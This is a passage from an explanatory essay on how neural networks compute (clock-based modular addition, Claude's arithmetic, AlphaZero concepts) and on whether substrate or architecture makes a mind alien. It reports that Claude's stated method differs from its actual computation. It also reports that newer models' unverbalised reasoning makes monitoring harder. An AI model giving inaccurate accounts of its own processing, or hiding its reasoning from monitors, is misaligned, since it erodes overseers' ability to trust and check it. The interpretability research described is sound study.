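The difference was supposed to depend on attention, which controls how much a transformer draws on each piece of its input. Networks that could adjust their attention were said to learn the clock, while networks with fixed, equal attention were said to learn the pizza.

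Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that both kinds of network use the same method. They downloaded trained networks from the earlier study and looked at all the neurons for a given circle together. In both the supposed clock network and the pizza network, two coordinates described more than 99% of the variation in what the first layer of neurons received, and the points formed the flat disc that comes from adding coordinates. They conclude that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice.

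They did find a different pattern in a simpler network that receives its two numbers side by side. Its points formed the surface of a doughnut, and adding the two sets of coordinates turns that surface into the disc.

Even so, all of these networks may use one general method. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues credit this finding to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), which compares the method to the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem implies, for instance, that the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. Of these numbers, only 2 leaves a remainder of 2 in both cases. Each circle similarly narrows down the answer, and together they identify one number.

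The newer account keeps the circles and the scoring, and mainly changes the steps between them. But Nanda and colleagues had described their tiny, single-task network as fully reverse-engineered. Since researchers could still disagree about its method almost three years later, claims to have fully explained a much larger network deserve some suspicion.

### Writing a procedure down afterwards

Humans can specify the circle method, since people have now written it down. That doesn't mean much, because people could have copied out the weights as soon as training ended, without understanding anything. "Put the numbers on circles and add the angles" is a much better specification, because a person can apply it to a clock of any size without the weights.

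Here the network carried out the procedure before any person had specified it, whereas in ordinary programming a person has to specify it first. Similarly, most English speakers say "a big red bus" rather than "a red big bus" for years before anyone shows them a rule about the order of adjectives, if anyone ever does.

Finding a good description can depend on having the right concepts. Networks can also learn to multiply on a 113-hour clock or a similar one, but for years their method looked much messier than the one for addition because it seemed to use every possible value of *k*. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that it looked this way because researchers had arranged the numbers in the wrong order.

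The right order comes from powers. On a clock with seven hours, numbered 0 to 6, the first six powers of 3 are:

| Power of 3 | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place on the clock | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

After this the sequence repeats. The numbers 6 and 4 are the 3rd and 4th powers, so their product is the 7th power, which is the same as the 1st, 3. This is correct, since 24 is three more than 21. If the numbers go round a circle in the order 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, multiplying them is adding angles again. With the numbers in this kind of order, a few values of *k* were enough to describe the network.

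Researchers who fail to explain a learned procedure may be describing it in the wrong terms, so their failure does not show that no short explanation exists.

### How Claude adds 36 and 59

A network trained only on addition might be a special case. A language model learns arithmetic from whatever sums appear in its training text, along with everything else it learns. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model Anthropic released in 2024, adds two-digit numbers.

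Most neurons in such a model take part in many unrelated tasks, which makes them hard to interpret one at a time. The researchers therefore trained a second model to imitate the first, using 30 million units called features in place of neurons. Only a few features are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as "Texas". The researchers traced how the features affected one another, then checked the results by suppressing or adding features in the original model.

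When Claude added 36 and 59, one group of features estimated the sum as near 92. In parallel, another group used the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum had to end in 5. The number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct sum.

The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. But when the researchers traced the features again for this longer conversation, they found the same ones as before.

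Their explanation is that Claude learned to add in one way and learned to explain addition in another. It learned to explain by imitating people's explanations of their own methods in its training text. Nothing in its training required the explanation to match what its weights did. This seems right, and it means the false account is no evidence that Claude was trying to deceive anyone.

The feature for 6 and 9 was active in some surprising places, including an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 and 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Since 9 and 9 make 18, the new last digit is good evidence that the feature does the addition.

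Researchers have found a similarly general procedure in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), which describes work by Feucht and colleagues, the same 28 neurons handle ordinary sums and calculations with months, weekdays and hours. The neurons that add 6 to 8 also help the model work out which month comes six months after August.

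### Why written reasoning can differ from the computation

Claude described its method after it had given the answer. Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. That text records only the word pieces the model produced, not the billions of multiplications it performed for each one.

The text a model has written so far resembles the notes that Turing's human computer leaves when pausing work, because anyone with the text and the weights can continue the computation. Neither the notes nor the text has to include the reasons for doing the work that way.

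A model can also take steps that never appear in its text. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin" straight away. Inside the model, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento", which showed that the model had used the state as an intermediate step.

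Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI has also reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Written reasoning is probably most informative when a model cannot solve a problem without it, because the text then has to contain some of the work. There will be fewer of these problems as models improve.

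### Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

People knew about circles and last digits before finding them in networks. A more capable system might use concepts that people don't have, and chess is a good place to look for them. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, and became stronger than any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* still found many human concepts in its network.

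Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for unfamiliar concepts. They represented a concept as a list of numbers, one for each neuron in a layer of the network. The concept's strength in a position is the sum of each neuron's activity multiplied by its number.

To find such a list, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with worse sequences it had considered. They looked for the list with the smallest numbers that still scored positions in the preferred sequence higher than those in the worse ones. (If AlphaZero seemed to be avoiding something, they looked for a lower score instead.) Suppose there are only three neurons, with activity 0.9, 0.2 and 0.5 in the preferred position and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.6 in the worse one. The list 1, 0, 0 scores them 0.9 and 0.3, so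 the first neuron is enough to tell them apart. Keeping the numbers small makes most of them 0, which helps leave out irrelevant neurons.

The researchers concentrated on positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then filtered the concepts in two ways:

- **Teachability.** An earlier version of AlphaZero, which rarely chose the right moves in positions that illustrated the concept, had to improve after training on some of them. The test used new positions. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
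- **Novelty.** The concept had to fit the network's activity in AlphaZero's own games better than its activity in games between human grandmasters. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Out of every 1,000 concepts, only 17 or 18 would pass both tests.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn 13 of the concepts. Each of them worked on three or four. They first solved puzzles based on these concepts, then studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Nobody gave them a name or a description for any concept. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's:

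| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25% correct to 47%. They improved on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

These results are encouraging but not very strong. Only four players took part, and some of the new puzzles may have been easier, although the researchers divided the puzzles at random. The players may also have just learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it less likely with players who look for unusual ideas all the time. A comparison group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have helped settle the question. The experiment with the earlier version of AlphaZero included such a comparison, and training on random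 positions helped much less than training on examples of the concept.

In one of the puzzles, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance exposed Black's king, which made it worthwhile for White to give up the queen later for a bishop and a knight, normally worth much less. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost the game.

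Chess players already know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but seeing the two combined surprised the grandmasters. The researchers found it hard to say what this puzzle had in common with others for the same concept. They suggested the concept involves using an opponent's weaknesses for long-term aims, but warned their description might not capture it fully. If the grandmasters learned it, they learned it from examples, as people learn grammar, and nobody has yet written the procedure down.

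### How much people can explain now

In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in their best cases, they found only a small fraction of what the model was doing. They did their tracing in a second model that copied Claude imperfectly, so some of what they traced may not happen in Claude.

Since then, two of the leading teams have turned away from trying to explain everything. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which includes Nanda, announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate practical problems. Lindsey announced a similar change at Anthropic a year later. The team there had long aimed to understand networks completely by breaking them into interpretable parts, but it now prioritizes safety research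 that could be useful within about 18 months.

One reason is that Anthropic needs to find out why its models sometimes misbehave, and a partial explanation may be enough for that. Lindsey also writes that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

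The Jacobian lens is one such tool. A Jacobian is a table that shows how much each output of a calculation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many of these tables to estimate which words the activity in a middle layer is pushing the model towards. For the question about Dallas, a good lens would show "Texas", although the model writes only "Austin". Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably, though they present it as an early result.

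A lens shows which concepts a model is using at some point, but not how the weights get from one concept to the next. It is a bit like seeing the intermediate totals in someone's calculation without the rules they used. A lens can reveal enough to catch a mistake or a hidden aim, but a person couldn't use it to write down the procedure.

The change in priorities is some evidence that full explanations of large models are a long way off, but weaker evidence that they are impossible, because a team with urgent problems would put off a slow project even if it expected the project to succeed. The network that did multiplication on a clock also looked hopelessly messy until someone put the numbers in the right order. But that network performed one exact operation with a simple mathematical structure, and much of what a language model learns, such as which words suit a letter of condolence, may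 have no such structure.

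## Whether substrate or architecture makes a mind alien

A network that adds by placing numbers on circles does arithmetic in a way few schoolchildren would recognise. This strangeness seems to come from how the calculation is organised rather than from the silicon, because a person who worked through the same weights on paper would also be placing numbers on circles.

Alien cognition is thinking whose organisation or concepts differ so much from ours that we misunderstand it if we imagine ourselves in its place. On one view, it comes from architecture, not substrate. Moving a computation from silicon to paper doesn't change the thinking, but reorganising the computation does, even if every answer stays the same. For digital machines, the claim about substrate is nearly true by definition. The claim about architecture is also right, but it leaves out what a system learns from, which may matter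 more than architecture.

### Electricity and clicking wheels

In 1950 Turing called it a superstition to attach importance, as many people did, to the fact that computers and nervous systems are both electrical. Babbage's Analytical Engine would have been entirely mechanical, and it was equivalent to an electronic computer in everything but speed and storage, so electricity can't matter to the theory. Brains and computers both use it because it carries signals quickly. The similarity is also weak, since chemistry matters at least as much as electricity in the nervous system, and some computers of the time stored their data as sound. Turing wrote that anyone looking for similarities should look for "mathematical analogies of function".

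His simplest example of a machine shows what he meant. A wheel clicks round to the next of three positions every second, unless someone holds it still with a lever. A lamp lights in the third position. This table describes the machine completely:

| Position now | Next, with the lever off | Next, with the lever on | Lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | Off |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | Off |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | On |

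The table does not depend on the wheel. It would also describe a child who moves a coin round three saucers once a second, leaves it alone whenever somebody raises a hand, and says "lit" when it reaches the third saucer.

Philosophers call this multiple realizability: the same state or process can exist in different materials. Hilary Putnam applied the idea to minds in the 1960s. An octopus may feel pain even though its brain is very different from ours. If it does, pain can't just be one kind of activity in a human brain. Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state, a state defined by its causes and effects, like the third position of the wheel.

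The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro used corkscrews to argue that interesting cases of multiple realizability are rarer than philosophers think. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design open a bottle in essentially the same way. A corkscrew with levers works differently from one that the user pulls, but the two have little in common except that both remove corks. The example suggests that changing a thing's material makes no difference to how it works unless the mechanism changes too.

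### Doing the same sum in different ways

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which one can describe a system that processes information:

- The computational level is what the system works out, and why.
- The algorithmic level is how it represents the information, and the steps it takes.
- The implementation level is the physical material that carries out those steps.

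Marr illustrated his three levels with a cash register. At the computational level, it adds prices. At the algorithmic level, it might use decimal digits and carry from one column to the next, as a pupil does, or it might use binary. At the implementation level, it might consist of toothed wheels or transistors. Substrate belongs to the implementation level, and most of an architecture belongs to the algorithmic level.

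The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn similarly distinguished two kinds of equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs. They are strongly equivalent if they also produce those outputs by the same steps, made up of the same basic operations. Pylyshyn thought that only a strongly equivalent program could explain how a person thinks.

Multiplication makes the difference clear. One system looks up products in a table that goes up to 12 × 12, and another multiplies by repeated addition:

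| | Lookup table | Repeated addition |
|---|---|---|
| Working for 7 × 8 | Find row 7 and column 8, read 56 | 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48, 56 |
| Time for 3 × 8 | The same as for 7 × 8 | A third as long |
| A likely slip on 7 × 8 | 63, from the next square in the row | 48, from stopping too soon |
| Effect of one wrong entry or rule | One product is wrong | Most products may be wrong |
| Answer to 7 × 13 | None | 91 |

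Up to 12 × 12, the two systems are weakly equivalent, since they give the same answers when nothing goes wrong, but they are not strongly equivalent. Either method could run on a chip, on paper or in someone's head without changing any entry in the table above.

Researchers can learn something about a system's organisation without opening it up, as the rows about time and slips suggest. In a 1966 experiment, the psychologist Saul Sternberg had people memorise up to six digits and then asked whether a particular digit was among them. Each additional digit added about 38 milliseconds to their response time, as if they were checking the digits one by one. But other psychologists later showed that checking all the digits at once, more slowly when there are more of them, could produce the same times. Such evidence narrows down the possible architectures but rarely leaves only one.

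### One network on a chip and on paper

Suppose a person with unlimited time works through a language model's computation by hand. The paper version is strongly equivalent to the version on the chip because it goes through the same multiplications and gets the same intermediate results. For the question about Dallas, the numbers that make up Claude's features for Texas would appear on the paper, and replacing them with the numbers for California would change the answer to "Sacramento".

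Computers round their results, so the order of a sum can affect the answer. Suppose a machine keeps only two significant figures. If it adds 4 to 100, it gets 104, which it rounds back to 100, and adding another 4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 100, it gets 108, which it rounds to 110. Chips divide long sums among many units, and different chips may add the parts in different orders. The same model can therefore produce slightly different numbers on two machines, and occasionally a different word. But the difference comes from the rounding and the order of the steps, not from the silicon, and a person with a pencil can copy both.

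Many people find it hard to believe that a stack of paper could think. The claim about substrate is only that any reasoning that goes on in the chip also goes on in the paper. It does not settle whether the paper could think, which is the question behind the Chinese room.

### A machine that looks up every reply

In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block designed a thought experiment that changes a machine's architecture without changing its answers. *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (McDermott, 2013) describes it in detail. From all possible hour-long typed conversations between a judge and a machine, programmers store every one in which the machine sounds like a sensible person. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, chooses one, and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it looks for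 conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

Nobody could tell this machine from a person in an hour of conversation. Block nevertheless concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belonged to its programmers. He took this to show that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it.

Like the table of conversations that Aaronson imagined, the machine would be far too large to fit in the observable universe. McDermott calculates that even if the judge mostly uses the 10,000 most common words, there are about 3 × 10<sup>367</sup> possible first messages, and the table would also have to cover about fifty exchanges. Block's answer to the objection about size was that matter might be infinitely divisible in some other part of the universe. The machine only has to be conceivable, because his point is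 about what intelligence is.

McDermott warns against picturing Block's machine as a smaller program with a few clever tricks. If the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks for the name, a program that stores the name needs far fewer entries than one with a separate set of conversations for every name. But a program that stores the name remembers things, which is one of the abilities Block's machine is supposed to lack.

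McDermott's main objection concerns where the table comes from. Programmers often speed up a program by computing its results in advance. If a program doubles a number and adds 1, and will only ever receive 0, 1, 2 or 3, the list 1, 3, 5, 7 can replace it. If scientists had a complete computer model of someone's mind, automatic rewriting of this kind could in principle turn it into Block's table, without programmers thinking up the replies. McDermott argues that if we grant mental states to the model, we should be willing to grant them to the rewritten version. He thinks people who find this absurd are looking at the small program that searches the table when they should consider the whole table.

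This shows that the table need not be trivial, but I don't think it shows that the table does any thinking during the conversation. Somebody or something has to do the doubling to produce the list 1, 3, 5, 7, but no doubling happens when the list is used. McDermott himself excludes a table that actors compiled by imagining every conversation, because it would record the actors' mental states. A table produced by a computer model seems to be a recording for much the same reason.

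Even someone who agrees with McDermott has to accept that the table and the model are organised very differently, although they give the same replies. If the table were a mind, it would produce conversation familiar to us in an extremely alien way.

### How far apart minds could be

Block's machine is one point in a large range of possibilities. In a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky imagines a map of all possible minds. Humans occupy a tiny dot on it because we all share one brain architecture. "Artificial intelligence" covers almost everything else, so calling a mind an AI gives little information about it.

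Yudkowsky wrote that any two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. People and petunias both depend on ATP synthase, a rotating molecular machine in their cells that has hardly changed in two billion years. Evolution rarely alters a part once many other parts depend on it, whereas two AI designs might have no parts in common. He also argued that a trillion bits can specify about two to the power of a trillion different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false. He advised against predicting what an AI system will do by imagining oneself in its place.

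In the comments, Phil Goetz agreed that the space is very large but rejected the argument from ATP synthase, because shared parts, like Lego bricks, can make very different things. Another commenter defended Yudkowsky by arguing that evolution has to reuse old parts and AI designers don't. This explains why AI designs can vary more than animals do, but not how much they will.

Goetz's objection seems right, and it also works in the other direction. Russian has no word for "the", but a Russian translation of *Hamlet* is still much more like *Hamlet* than any menu is. Similarly, we can't tell how alike two minds are from knowing that one runs on neurons and the other on transistors.

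The counting argument has a related weakness. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, proves that there are infinitely many possible minds if a mind is a kind of program. Copying a mind whose favourite number is *N* and changing that number to *N* + 1 produces a different mind, and repeating this produces as many as one likes. Adding a delay of one more nanosecond after every step also works. Unless the delays became very long, these minds would find one another familiar. We therefore can't infer from the size of the space how far apart its members are, and we can infer even less about the small part of it that engineers will explore, especially if they keep training their systems on human writing.

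The argument does imply that nothing guarantees similarity. In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology*, Wolfram uses the weather as an example. By his Principle of Computational Equivalence, the swirling of a storm is as sophisticated a computation as anything in a brain. But its details don't match human purposes or ideas, so he calls it an alien intelligence. Most people would say a storm isn't intelligent, and they may well be right. Still, if Wolfram's principle is true, two systems can perform equally sophisticated computations and have almost nothing else in common.

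### Strange and familiar intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) offer a more practical way to describe these differences. They call an intelligence familiar to the degree that it thinks like us and strange to the degree that it doesn't. It is outwardly familiar if it acts as we do in tasks that take intelligence, and inwardly familiar if it does so by the same mechanisms. In these terms, Block's machine is outwardly familiar but inwardly strange.

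Some of the factors they list are architectural, such as how much a system does at once, what shortcuts it takes and how it checks for errors. Others are learned, such as habits, skills and cultural practices. They also mention that AI systems have an inorganic substrate, but their comparison of animals suggests that this matters less. They consider octopuses stranger than dogs, but octopuses, dogs and people all have brains made of neurons, so substrate can't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms.

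Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI systems to combine superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make. Their main example is the image classifier, a program that labels pictures. Researchers can alter a picture so slightly that people see no change, yet the classifier gives it a completely wrong label. Critics have often concluded that classifiers don't really understand their categories.

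In 2019 Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found evidence for another explanation. They altered pictures of, say, dogs until a classifier labelled them as cats, then trained a new network on these pictures with the label "cat". The pictures looked mislabelled to a person, yet the new network did far better than chance at recognising ordinary pictures of cats. The invisible alterations must therefore have contained patterns that real pictures of cats also have.

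Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system lacks general intelligence, any more than optical illusions show that people lack it. By the same reasoning, a high IQ score doesn't show that a system has broad abilities, because the test was designed for people, whose abilities tend to go together. This seems a sensible rule for judging AI systems. It also matters where the classifier's strange patterns came from. They were already in the photographs, and the network used them because its training rewarded anything that helped predict the label.

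### What the substrate still affects

Substrate can shape architecture. A neuron takes a few milliseconds to respond, and a person can recognise a picture in about half a second. The computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out in 1982 that this leaves time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, so a brain has to do many things at once. A chip that performs billions of steps a second could do them one after another.

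The connections between neurons are unreliable, so a brain can't depend on any single one, and it has to run on about 20 watts. Chips, in turn, influence the design of AI models. Transformers became the standard design for language models partly because they can process all the words of a training text at once, so they made better use of the chips engineers already had than earlier networks, which read one word at a time. And because engineers can copy digital weights exactly, thousands of copies of a model can share what each has learned, while people have to teach one another slowly through language.

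These are good reasons to expect brains and computers to be organised differently, but in each of them substrate affects thinking only through architecture. A brain simulated on a chip would keep the brain's parallel arrangement and spare connections, although the chip needs neither. Its speed would change, which matters if strong AI means having human abilities, because a mind computed on paper would be too slow to catch a ball.

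Analogue devices are a harder case. Some old calculating machines contained a ball that rolled on a spinning disc. The further the ball was from the centre, the faster it turned, so its total rotation added up a continuously changing quantity. A person with a pencil can get very close to the same answer by dividing the time into short intervals and adding up a figure for each, but that changes the process as well as the material. If thinking depends on continuous quantities in the brain in a similar way, moving it to a digital computer would change it at least slightly, though nobody knows how much the change would matter.

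Some people who think substrate is crucial are talking about consciousness. Searle held that brains cause conscious experience through their biology, and that simulating a brain doesn't produce experience, just as simulating a fire doesn't burn anything down. The neuroscientist Anil Seth suspects that consciousness depends on being alive. Brains constantly predict and regulate the state of the bodies that keep them alive, and a computer has no body to maintain.

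Both views are compatible with a computer reaching the same conclusions as a brain by the same steps, and Searle accepted that a computer could simulate a brain. Searle and Seth could therefore be right about experience even if the claim about cognition is also true. If strong AI means having a mind, and a mind requires experience, then on their view the substrate could determine whether a machine is a strong AI. A machine that reasoned exactly as we do but felt nothing would also be very alien, though comparing its reasoning with ours wouldn't reveal this.

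### Training data as a third factor

Two people with similar brains can think very differently because they grew up in different places. Researchers can study the same effect in controlled experiments with neural networks, by training one architecture on several datasets or several architectures on one dataset.

One approach is to compare networks with brains. Researchers show the same photographs to a network and to people in a scanner, then look for a formula that predicts the brain activity from the network's activity. They test the formula on new photographs and report the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none.

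Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024) made controlled comparisons among 224 models in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*. Models with very different architectures predicted brain activity about equally well when other things were equal. The images the models were trained on made the largest and most consistent difference.

Training a network on more images does not always make it better at predicting the activity of neurons. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* (2024) compared two network designs, each trained on four sets of images. With both designs, the version trained on about a million labelled photographs from ImageNet predicted neural activity better than one trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

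Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, trained eight versions of one vision model from scratch, so that they could vary its size, the amount of training and the type of image separately. They compared the versions with brain scans of eight people who had each looked at 10,000 scenes, and with magnetic recordings of four others. All three factors mattered:

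- Training tripled the average correlation for the largest version, from 0.03 to 0.09. Half of the final score was in place after only 2% of the training.
- A version about 50 times the size of the smallest one scored 11% higher.
- Three versions with the same design each learned from 10 million images, which were either ordinary photographs, satellite pictures or microscope pictures of cells. Models that had learned from ordinary photographs were the most like brains.

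The similarities also developed in order, first with the brain areas that handle simple visual features and only much later with those at the front of the brain. All eight versions were transformers, however, so the experiment tested the effect of size but not whether a wholly different architecture would have resembled the brain as closely.

*Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) initially found that transformers and convolutional networks, an older design that scans an image in small patches, differed in how well they matched people's behaviour. The difference disappeared when the comparison included only recent designs. The study couldn't separate the effect of the training method from that of the amount of data, because models trained by some methods were also trained on far more images.

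In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) compared networks with different designs, tasks and training data, and found that the patterns of activity the networks shared were also the ones that best matched human brains. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these patterns had little effect on its similarity to the brain. This is good evidence against the idea that silicon makes a visual system alien, since the most brain-like parts of these networks hardly depend on how the networks were built.

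But all of these scores need careful interpretation. Conwell and colleagues noticed that models with clearly different internal activity predicted brains about equally well, which suggests that the formulas linking models to brains are too flexible. *Representation Biases* (2026) describes another problem. A network can use two features equally well and still devote much more of its activity to the simpler one. If two systems both respond strongly to colour and weakly to a more complex feature, comparing their activity will mostly show how similarly they handle colour, even if each uses the complex feature to make decisions.

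The correlations themselves are often low. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain* (2024), researchers found that part of the human visual system has a bias towards seeing animals, and they trained a network further so that it shared this bias. The training raised the network's correlation with that part of the brain in 16 people from 0.08 to 0.18, which still left most of the brain's activity unexplained.

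### Whether all networks converge on one picture of the world

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the idea that networks become more alike as they grow and improve, whatever data they learn from, because all of the data reflect one underlying reality. Even a network trained only on text and one trained only on pictures should therefore become more alike. The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

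Huh and colleagues tested this with 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each picture, they found the ten other pictures that a vision model represented most similarly, and for its caption, the ten other captions that a language model represented most similarly. The score is the average share of these neighbours that the two lists have in common. If each list had only two entries, for example, a vision model might place a beach nearest to a harbour and a desert, while a language model might place it nearest to a harbour and a swimming pool. The lists share one neighbour out of two, so the beach scores 0.5. Better language models had higher scores, which the researchers took as a sign of convergence.

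Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, think the test was too easy. Among only 1,024 pictures, a car's nearest neighbour may be some other vehicle simply because there is nothing closer. Among millions, a vision model can find a car at the same angle and a language model can find a caption about the same make of car, and these are rarely the same item. They repeated the test with many more pictures to choose from:

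| Comparison | Number of items | Shared neighbours out of ten |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model and language model | 1,024 | 13.5% |
| Vision model and language model | 15 million | 0.8% |
| Two models of the same kind | 1 million or 15 million | Mostly between a third and two thirds |

When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of items instead of the nearest ten, the overlap between vision and language models stayed about the same regardless of the number of pictures. Both kinds of model group items into the same broad categories, such as cars and birds, but arrange the items within each category differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to a length of between 100 and 250 words. They compare the models to animals that live in overlapping but different perceptual worlds, such as a tick that senses heat and a bat that senses echoes.

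A second problem is that some measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when there is no real similarity. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by shuffling the captions, so that each picture had the wrong one, and measuring how similar the models still seemed. Across 204 pairs of models, the correction cut the correlation between one standard measure of overall similarity and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, and the scores no longer rose steadily with size. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks converge on which things are close to one another, but not on a common overall map. Koepke and colleagues reply that ten neighbours out of 1,024 is still a coarse test.

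Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, found that caption quality also affects the result. With detailed captions carefully written by people, better language models matched vision models more closely, with a correlation of 0.66 across 21 models. With short, noisy captions from Wikipedia, the correlation was 0.46. A model's score on mathematical problems had no clear relation to how closely it matched vision models, perhaps because photographs contain little that helps with algebra. Vision and language models shared about 30% of their neighbours on the better captions, compared with about 50% for two models of the same kind. Since Herbst and colleagues also used only 1,024 pictures at a time, their findings are compatible with agreement on broad categories alone.

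These comparisons are also a fair test of whether training data or architecture matters more. The main vision models and the language models are all transformers running on similar chips, yet those trained on pictures differ considerably from those trained on text. Language models from different companies, which vary in design but learn from similar text, agree closely. In the study by Koepke and colleagues, six of them ordered the items within a category almost identically, with correlations between 0.94 and 0.98.

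Vision and language models also learn by different methods, and Balestriero and LeCun (2026) argue in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* that this matters a great deal. They studied networks that learn by matching two views of something. They prove that if both views are always observations of the same scene, networks trained separately on text and on pictures will learn the same representation, apart from a rotation, just as turning a map upside down doesn't change which towns are near each other. Predicting the next word uses much worse views, since two parts of one document may describe different things. Training on good views needed 42 times fewer examples to reach the same agreement with vision models. A text network with 109 million parameters trained this way matched vision models better than any ordinary language model they tested, including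 one with 72 billion.

Whether two systems develop similar concepts may therefore depend more on which examples they are trained to treat as the same thing than on their size, or even on whether they process images or text.

### Human and machine concepts

People learn from pictures, speech, text and their own actions, so it is unclear which networks should resemble them most. In 2025 Changde Du and colleagues studied this by repeatedly giving AI models three objects from a set of 1,854 and asking which was the odd one out. From 4.7 million answers they worked out 66 dimensions that predicted the models' choices. Many were easy to name, such as whether something is an animal or food, and they resembled the dimensions that explain people's choices in the same task.

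Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, found that a language model represents a description of a scene in a similar way to how the brain's higher visual areas represent the scene itself when someone looks at it. Neither the model's silicon substrate nor its lack of visual input prevented the resemblance.

The likeness between language models and people is weaker in the details, as is the likeness between vision and language models. Chen Shani and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models group words into broadly the same categories as people do, but poorly capture how typical each member is. People consider a robin a much better example of a bird than a penguin, but the models reflect this difference only faintly.

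Similar concepts also don't guarantee similar reasoning. Braun et al. (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared language models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters and found that they represent their inputs in similar ways but often disagree when they reason about them. Untrained models were more alike than trained ones, scoring 0.86 for similarity against 0.61. That score may be partly inflated, since it comes from the kind of measure that Gröger and colleagues found unreliable. Still, the result suggests that some of the likeness comes from the models' shared design and that training can make them less alike.

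Braun et al. compare this to mammals, whose early visual areas are much alike even though their systems for planning and acting differ greatly between species. If the same is true of people and AI systems, they could divide the world into much the same things and still reason about them in ways that surprise each other.
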